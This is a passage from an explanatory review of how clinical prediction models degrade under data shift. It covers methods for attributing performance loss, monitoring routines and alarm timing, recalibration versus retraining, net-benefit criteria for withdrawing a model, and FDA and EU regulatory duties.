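In the lactate example, 35% of the shared group have an order, and the three parts are +0.040, −0.013 and +0.063 (which add up to 0.089 before rounding). This again attributes the loss to the inputs. Cai and colleagues' method can also compare patients with the same outcome instead of the same features, which attributes the whole loss to the middle part, as in the second row of the table. The method doesn't require a full graph, but someone still has to choose whether to hold the features or the outcome fixed.

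The paper's examples come from census data and satellite images, not from health care. One model predicted whether people had a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where the researchers trained it, and for 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of this loss to the middle part. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states and affects employment. When they added education and trained a new model, still only on data from West Virginia, it was right for 70% of people in Maryland.

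The satellite example helps explain why training methods that make old and new data look alike have had disappointing results. One such method reduced the performance loss from changed inputs, but the loss from the changed relation between the model's internal summary and the outcome grew, so the model did no better overall.

### Down to single variables

For a model with 20 features, it is too vague to say that the inputs changed. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that divides the loss further without a full causal graph. The user only has to separate baseline features, such as age and sex, from the rest. The method first splits the loss into parts due to changes in the baseline features, in the other features given the baseline ones, and in the outcome given all of them. For each non-baseline feature,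 it then calculates how well a change in that feature alone would reproduce the pattern of losses across groups of patients. It averages these results with the Shapley formula and gives confidence intervals.

The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts readmission within 30 days at a large American hospital that serves many poorer patients. The model was right for 70% of patients overall but only 53% of those with heart failure. Most of the loss came from differences in the patients' features. Comparing the averages of each variable helped little because nearly all of them differed. The new method identified two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental illness or substance use in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this believable because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence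 intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

Without a graph, the method must rely on assumptions about how a change in one variable would affect the others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, tests such assumptions. Its method, SHIFT, first tests whether the model's accuracy has fallen unacceptably for any sizeable group of patients, and then tests which variables could account for the loss.

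They moved another readmission model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. In one group, which made up 41.8% of the new patients, it fell by 15.4%. The number of earlier emergency visits was the leading explanation both for the change in inputs and for the change in risk given the inputs. The researchers suspected that the variable might mean something different at the two hospitals, and they found that software had extracted the count differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a group with a significant loss from changed inputs. That doesn't prove the loss had disappeared, but they had used the method to find a fault they could fix without retraining the model.

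### Which links with the outcome have changed?

A hospital may already suspect concept shift and want to know which features are involved. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose a method called SGShift, which keeps the old model and fits a correction to it on new patients:

new log odds = old model's log odds + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ

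A penalty on the size of the corrections shrinks most of them to zero, leaving corrections only for features whose link with the outcome seems to have changed. One version also adds a fake copy of each feature. These copies have the same correlations as the originals but no link of their own with the outcome. To limit false findings, this version selects a real feature only if its correction is clearly larger than its copy's.

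A relation can change a lot and still contribute little to a particular measure of loss. If the correction in the lactate example also includes a constant, the constant falls by 0.6 and the weight of an order falls from 3.6 to 2.5. SGShift would therefore select the order, although the changed relation's share in the first split of the Brier score was only −0.014.

The researchers tested SGShift on health data in which they had changed how known features relate to the outcome. When they had changed only a few features, the version of SGShift that uses fake copies of features separated changed from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99. Comparing the SHAP values of two separately trained models reached only 0.76 to 0.82. In a dataset on hospital costs, SGShift found more than half of the changed features with 100 new patients and over 85% with 500, with 5% of the unchanged features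 wrongly flagged.

On real data, the results are harder to check. For a model that predicts hospital admission with COVID-19, the main change after Omicron arrived was a weaker link between respiratory failure and admission. This fits other evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less severely, but the researchers looked for that explanation after seeing the result. A model that recognises lupus from gene activity had an AUROC of 1.0 in people of European ancestry and 0.84 in people of Asian ancestry. SGShift picked out six of 1,000 genes in this test, but Lyu and colleagues caution that SGShift finds differences in prediction and is not designed to identify biological causes.

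*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar-sounding method that explains changes in a model's average prediction, not in its performance, and so requires no outcomes. In a set of breast cancer cases, the predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower after January 1989 than during that month, and one change in the appearance of the cells explained most of the fall. Applied to the lactate model, the method would correctly attribute the rise in average predicted risk, from 10% to 31%, to the extra orders, but it could not show whether 31% was right.

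### What can make the shares wrong

To divide a loss of performance among its causes, a hospital needs current outcomes, which come with delays and distortions. For example, if staff prevent deaths that the model predicted, the measured loss grows, and methods for dividing it may list the better care as a cause.

The data from the two periods also have to overlap. Zhang and colleagues' weights only work if every kind of patient in the new data could also have occurred in the old data. When the Boston hospital changed its code for heart rate, no old patient had a value under the new code, so no weighting of old patients could have made them resemble the new ones. Cai and colleagues' method needs less overlap, because it counts unfamiliar patients separately. But if a classifier can tell every old patient from every new one, the shared group is empty and the method can't compare the two periods.

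A method can't assign a share of the loss to a cause that nobody recorded. Wu, Wu and Zou (2021), in *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, trained a model to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from each of three American hospitals and tested each model on X-rays from the other two. They could compare the patients' age, sex and other diagnoses, the angle of the X-ray and the shape of the image. Together these factors explained 27% of the loss on average. For one pair of hospitals, the AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.737 and the factors explained 60% of the fall, with the angle of the X-ray contributing most. For two other pairs they explained almost nothing. Wu and colleagues' method shows the unexplained remainder, but a method that forces the shares to add up to the whole loss will attribute the effect of an unrecorded cause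 to something else.

Small samples make the shares unreliable. In a simulation where the correct share for the changed relation was 0.169, Zhang and colleagues' method had a typical error of about 0.18 with 1,000 records, 0.12 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 50,000. Their intensive care study had only 250 patients from the South, so the 29.5% assigned to age is probably less precise than it looks. With few patients, SHIFT may leave a long list of possible explanations, because it keeps each variable unless the data rule it out.

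### What repair each diagnosis suggests

| Main source of the loss | Repair to consider |
|---|---|
| More of the familiar patients whom the model finds difficult | Retrain on old records, giving such patients more weight |
| Patients whom the training data hardly covered | Collect outcomes for them and retrain |
| Similar patients now have a different risk | Recalibrate or retrain on current outcomes, or add a missing feature |
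| A variable recorded or extracted differently | Correct the data before changing the model |
| A new rule for ordering a test | Recalibrate, then consider replacing the order with other features |

The first three rows largely follow Cai and colleagues. A hospital can check its diagnosis of a performance loss by testing the repair on patients it has set aside. In the lactate example, this test would reveal the mistake in the first split. If a change in the inputs had caused the loss, retraining on reweighted old records should help. Reweighting would leave the sepsis rate among old patients with an order at 47%, however, so the retrained model would be identical to the old one. Correcting the two predicted risks with current outcomes would lower the Brier score from 0.151 to 0.086.

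## How should a hospital monitor, update or withdraw a model?

A hospital should check a model's inputs and alerts every day and compare its predicted risks with outcomes as these become known. Inputs and alerts can give an early warning, but the hospital needs outcomes to tell whether the predictions are wrong, and those come late. Before the model goes live, the hospital should therefore name the person who will decide, on incomplete evidence, whether it stays on during an investigation. If the hospital finds a fault, it should first try the smallest repair that addresses it.

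### A working routine

The simplest tool is a dated log of every change that could affect the model, such as a new protocol, laboratory method, diagnosis code or software version. Davis and colleagues suggest that a team also track changes in clinical guidelines, data standards and health policy, so that the hospital can plan for a change before it takes effect. In the lactate example, the team couldn't tell from the number of orders whether sepsis or testing had increased, but could tell from a log entry recording the start of the screening protocol.

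The log should record how often staff order a test as well as how the laboratory runs it. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) searched for shifts in the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their software detected no shift when two of the hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015. It did detect shifts at a third hospital after the numbers of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed.

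The routine checks differ in how quickly they work and in what they miss.

| Check | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible input values | Same day | Valid values whose meaning has changed |
| Number of tests ordered, predicted risks and alerts | Days | Whether the predictions are wrong |
| Predicted against observed cases | Weeks, plus the wait for outcomes | Errors that cancel out |
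| The same comparison by risk level and patient group | Months | Changes in small groups |
| Reports from staff | Any time | Patients for whom no alert appeared |

The hospital also has to decide who acts on a warning. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk in which Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals to settle who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. Schabacker heads ECRI, an American nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices. The article distinguishes the authority to override the tool immediately, suspend it across a unit, and bring it back into use, and recommends drills to test whether the arrangement works. The person who can suspend a model should be reachable at night and shouldn't need the vendor's consent.

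### How fast can an alarm be?

Suppose a model scores 200 patients a week and predicts an average risk of 10%, so the hospital expects 20 cases a week. The weekly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2. If the true risk rises to 13%, an average week brings 26 cases, only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected number. Over four weeks, the hospital expects 80 cases with a standard deviation of 8.5, but 104 occur on average, 2.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

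| Patients with known outcomes | Expected cases | Average actual cases | Distance in standard deviations | Chance of crossing a limit of 2 | Chance of crossing a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (200) | 20 | 26 | 1.4 | 29% | 9% |
| Four weeks (800) | 80 | 104 | 2.8 | 78% | 43% |
| Eight weeks (1,600) | 160 | 208 | 4.0 | 96% | 81% |

A lower limit catches the change sooner but causes more false alarms. If a hospital checks weekly with a limit of 2, it can expect about 1.4 false alarms for excess cases a year from one model, or about 40 from 30 models. With a limit of 3, one model gives a false alarm about once every six or seven years.

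The hospital must also wait for patients' outcomes. If the model predicts death within 28 days, the outcomes for the first four weeks of patients are complete only after eight weeks, by which time staff have seen 1,600 scores from the faulty model. If it predicts survival for a year, the hospital needs 56 weeks to collect the same evidence.

A change that affects only some patients takes even longer to detect. If a group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, the same rise from 10% to 13% within that group takes 40 weeks to reach 2.8 standard deviations. A small hospital with 20 patients a week would wait just as long to detect that rise across all its patients. Davis and colleagues propose that such hospitals explore pooling their monitoring through the networks that already exchange health records between organisations.

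Monitoring software can also be slow to detect a change because it counts cases over too long a period. Suppose the hospital adds up all cases since it introduced the model, and patients' risk rises after two years of accurate predictions. Four weeks later there are still 24 more cases than expected, but the expected total is now 2,160 with a standard deviation of 44, so the excess is only about half a standard deviation. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) therefore recommends restarting the count each month or quarter.

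That test also makes errors less likely to cancel out. It sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and keeps four running totals for each group, including the expected and observed cases. In simulations with ten groups, it raised a false alarm in about 5% of runs. When the model's predictions were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.8, the test detected the fault in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. The hospital in this example would need ten weeks to collect data on that many patients.

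### Watching the inputs while outcomes are pending

Changes in inputs can trigger an alarm much sooner. If the hospital with 200 patients a week introduced the lactate protocol, it would see 127 lactate orders in the first week instead of the expected 34, a difference of more than 17 standard deviations. Staff would then find the reason in the log and could pause the model or disregard the order until outcomes arrive.

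Subasri and colleagues tested a more general alarm of this kind. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then used a statistical test that doesn't require patient outcomes to compare its outputs for earlier and later patients. They found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but when they compared 14 days of patients at a time, the test flagged April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown.

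Some of the shifts they found came with large drops in AUROC. After the change in BNP testing, it fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system, and after the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 among patients with digestive diseases. The researchers checked many diagnostic groups, some of them small, so chance may explain part of the largest drops. This kind of alarm can't detect a change that affects only P(Y|X), and neither can alarms that use feature attributions.

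An alarm that a model's inputs have changed is a reason to investigate, and sometimes to pause the model, but not to retrain it automatically. Davis and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs may need no update unless it affects accuracy in a way that matters clinically.

### Repairs in order of strength

Once the hospital knows why a model's performance fell, it can choose a repair. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a 2026 review on diabetic kidney disease, recommends setting limits in advance and responding in steps, first adjusting the intercept and slope, then retraining only if necessary. The amounts of data below are rough guides for a model with a few dozen features or fewer.

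| Repair | Fault it fits | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the data feed | A code, unit or field has changed | Examples of the old and new format, no outcomes | The values come back, but staff now record them for different reasons |
| Reset the intercept | Level drift | About 100 cases | The average becomes right while some groups get worse predictions |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | Level drift, with risks also too extreme or too close together | A hundred to a few hundred cases | Errors in ranking remain |
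| Re-estimate the weights | Structural drift | At least 10 to 20 cases for each weight | The new weights reflect chance |
| Retrain, with new features if needed | Structural drift in a complex model, or a signal that has disappeared | Often thousands of patients | The model learns from too few patients, or from outcomes its own alerts have changed |
| Withdraw the model | No repair works, or none is ready in time | None | Staff lose a tool that was still helping some patients |

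Resetting the intercept adds one constant to every patient's log odds. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of children with Kawasaki disease, did this because the complication its model predicts, a large coronary aneurysm, affected 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. If nothing else differed, a model moved from the first city to the second would have to multiply every patient's odds by 4.4, which turns a 5% risk into 19%. With 100 cases among 1,000 patients, a hospital can estimate such a factor to within about 20%.

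Resetting the intercept changes a single constant, so it can't correct errors that differ between groups. Suppose a model gives everyone a 10% risk, and the true risk stays at 10% for half the patients but rises to 16% for the other half. Resetting the intercept to match the new average gives everyone 13%. The model then overestimates risk in the first group, where it had been correct, and still underestimates it in the second.

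The lactate example shows how the next two repairs differ. Resetting the intercept of the frozen model gives a risk of about 15.5% with an order and 0.5% without one, so the model predicts two cases among the 365 untested patients when there are five. Adjusting the slope as well gives the true risks, 15% and 1.4%. Neither repair improves the ranking of patients, and re-estimating the weight wouldn't either, since the order is the model's only feature. To improve the ranking, the hospital would have to retrain the model with a new feature, such as the lactate result.

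### Small repairs often beat large ones

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested what happens when a hospital refits a model on too few patients. They built a model to predict death within a year of a lung transplant, using American patients from 2007 to 2009 (17.8% of whom died), and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015 (13.2% of whom died). They updated it every three months with data from either the newest quarter alone (about 456 patients and 60 deaths) or the latest eight quarters.

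| Repair every quarter | Numbers estimated | Calibration slope, newest quarter only | Calibration slope, eight quarters | AUROC, newest quarter only | AUROC, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.605 | 0.608 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.601 | 0.607 |
| All weights | 15 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.570 | 0.602 |

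When the refitted models had only 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 parameters, their predictions were far too extreme and their calibration slope fell to 0.02. Using eight quarters of data mostly fixed this, but the refitted models still ranked patients no better than the 2009 model did. Recalibration worked about equally well with small and large amounts of data.

The comparison was too favourable to updating in one respect: the researchers updated each model with one quarter's results and tested it on the next quarter's patients, but a real hospital would have waited a year to learn who had survived. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, criticised this and built the delay into their own test. They followed a model that predicted whether patients admitted with COVID-19 to 12 New York hospitals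 would survive for 28 days. It was trained on patients admitted in March and April 2020, of whom 77% survived, compared with 89% of the 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years.

After every 500 new patients, software checked the model's calibration in the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points.

| Repair | Average gap between predicted and observed risk | AUROC |
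|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 0.758 |
| Intercept | 2.1 points | 0.753 |
| Intercept and slope | 1.6 points | 0.755 |
| All weights | 1.4 points | 0.749 |

Changing one number removed more than 80% of the gap, as expected with level drift. Refitting did no harm here, probably because the model had few features and the 2,000 patients included roughly 200 deaths. Levy and colleagues recalibrated the intercept and slope because this needs fewer patients than refitting. At 200 patients a week, even their window would take ten weeks to fill, and the outcomes would take another four weeks.

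Statistical tests can help choose among the repairs. Vergouwe and colleagues (2017) ordered the options from no change to a complete refit, which re-estimates every weight. They designed a procedure that tests the options together, because testing each one separately would lead to unnecessary updates too often. In the lung transplant study, this procedure led to half as many updates as the fixed schedule. But with only one quarter of data, it selected a complete refit in five of its 12 updates, and the calibration slope fell to 0.12.

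*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) describes a later test. In simulations, it usually recommended little or no change when only the mix of patients changed, a new intercept when the outcome rate changed, and a refit when the relationships between features and outcome changed. On real hospital admissions, however, small samples led it to err in the opposite direction from the earlier test, choosing simpler updates than later results justified. Choosing too simple an update is usually safer than choosing too complex a one, because a correction that is slightly too weak still ranks patients in the same order as the old model.

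### By the calendar or after an alarm?

Models can drift between scheduled updates, although a fixed schedule is easy to plan. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on 2003 data from admissions to American veterans' hospitals and followed them for nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients, with an AUROC of about 0.75 according to Van Calster and colleagues, but they overestimated risk as kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. The overestimate grew in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and neural network. The researchers concluded that hospitals should respond to periods of rapid drift and not rely only on updates every year or two.

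Their group then built an alarm for this purpose, described in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020). The software adjusts a calibration curve as each outcome arrives and checks whether errors are growing. If they are, it raises an alarm and suggests which recent patients to use for updating the model. In simulations, most of those patients came from after the drift began, so data from before the drift affected the update only slightly.

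A later study by the same group tried monitoring a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the monitoring system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. According to the summary in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, this gave better calibration than leaving the model alone or retraining it every year.

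Subasri and colleagues also found that updating after an alarm worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version updated the Toronto model every 120 days at most, using the previous 60 days of patients. Longer training made the network forget older patterns. They report that updating after alarms raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a frozen model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. The AUROC can't exceed 1, so the frozen model would have scored at most 0.56. If the updated model scored about 0.85, the frozen one would have been worse than chance. The comparison of strategies is more useful than that number, although the best settings may not suit another hospital.

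Frequent retraining can still help where patients are numerous and outcomes arrive within hours. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a 2026 simulation on real records, compared weekly retraining with no retraining. Weekly retraining gave a Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.123 without retraining, and a calibration intercept of 0.03, compared with 0.32. But for the Australian admission model described earlier, retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. All these tests used stored records, so they don't show whether updating improved anyone's care.

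Retraining on several years of data also leaves a model slightly out of date from the start. Jenkins and colleagues explain that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year training period, the new model's predictions will match the risk in the middle of that period rather than at the end. One remedy they describe is to estimate the weights from all the data and then set the baseline risk from recent data.

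### Why an update changes alerts and reasons

Recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, but it can change how many cross a fixed threshold. Suppose the hospital in the lactate example alerts staff at a predicted risk of 20%. Recalibration lowers the predicted risk of tested patients from 47% to 15%, so all alerts stop, including those for 95 of the 100 patients with sepsis. The hospital must therefore reconsider the threshold whenever it recalibrates the model.

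Davis and colleagues note that a vendor's licence may forbid recalibration. In that case, the hospital may still be able to change the alert threshold. Raising it has the same effect on alerts as lowering the model's intercept, but the displayed risk remains wrong, and a clinician may act on it.

New weights can also change which patients the model flags. Suppose a model has a baseline log odds of −2.4 and two yes-or-no features, and an update raises the first feature's weight from 1.0 to 1.3 and lowers the second's from 1.2 to 0.9.

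| Patient | Risk before the update | Risk after the update |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 20% (19.8%) | 25% |
| Second feature only | 23% | 18% |
| Both features | 45% | 45% |

At a threshold of 20%, the first patient now gets an alert and the second no longer does, although neither patient has changed. The third patient's risk stays the same, but the main reason shown beside it switches from the second feature to the first if the two features are equally common among the reference patients. A new reference distribution can also reorder the reasons, even if the weights stay the same.

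Clinicians need to know when a model has been updated so that they don't mistake a change in its predictions for a change in the patient. Davis and colleagues cite a surgical risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, which shows a banner after each update, tells users to expect different predictions and invites them to report concerns. They think a major revision, or the return of a model after a pause, may need more explanation than a banner allows.

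### When to switch a model off

A model has lost its purpose if patients would do as well or better without it. One way to judge this is net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the number of cases caught:

net benefit = true alerts − false alerts × threshold / (1 − threshold)

A threshold of 20% means that staff accept up to four false alarms for each true one, so net benefit subtracts a quarter of a true alarm for each false one. At 10%, they accept up to nine, and net benefit subtracts a ninth. Net benefit is zero when there are no alerts.

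| Lactate model, per 1,000 patients | Net benefit at a 20% threshold | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the protocol | +57.5 | +70 |
| After the protocol, frozen | −40 | +35 |
| After the protocol, recalibrated | 0 | +35 |

At the 20% threshold, the frozen model is worse than no model. Recalibration stops the harm only because the model then never raises an alert, so the hospital should withdraw it until a better version is ready. At the 10% threshold, the model has lost half its value but is still worth keeping. The 20% result resembles a real case. Levy and colleagues found that without updates, their COVID-19 model had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, and that updating generally made the net benefit positive.

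Calculating net benefit requires outcomes, and some faults need action before those are known. A hospital has good reason to suspend a model at once if a major data feed has failed and the software is filling in the missing values, if alerts have multiplied and nobody can explain why, or if a logged change has removed the meaning of a feature the model depends on heavily. A slow fall in calibration usually leaves time to repair the model, provided the hospital has enough recent outcomes and the right to alter it.

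Switching off a model carries risks, because staff may rely on its alerts and have stopped making some checks themselves. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, such as the screening rule it used before. Davis and colleagues add that the hospital must tell users about the pause and meet their need for information during it. The hospital can keep the suspended model running with its scores hidden, and test a repair on current patients before the person responsible decides whether to restart it.

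### What regulators require

Regulators place most duties after deployment on the manufacturer. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan specifies which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan suits scheduled retraining, but it doesn't give a hospital the right to recalibrate a vendor's product. Some prediction software falls outside the legal definition of a device, so these rules don't cover it.

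The FDA is also looking for better ways to monitor devices in use. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker announced on 18 November 2026 that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and he gave no timetable. ECRI had also started accepting reports about AI through its network for reporting device problems, and had received the first.

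*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for surveillance after a device reaches the market. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. These organisations must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, if they have reason to think it poses a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

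### What hospitals do in practice

Published accounts contain little about monitoring after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary by a physician, cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system. Some hospitals may have had one without describing it, so this finding is weak evidence of what hospitals do.

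QRISK's developers update it every year, and the American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk models twice a year. Davis and colleagues reported in 2022 that Vanderbilt planned to retrain its suicide-risk model on newer data and then maintain it using monitoring designed for that model. Elsewhere, staff have been the first to notice a problem, as with the sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan.

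Even hospitals that maintain their models systematically usually treat all patients as one population. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), a study of surgical models between 2014 and 2023, monitored and updated its models this way to reflect current practice. This approach can restore a model's average performance while its predictions for one group of patients get worse.
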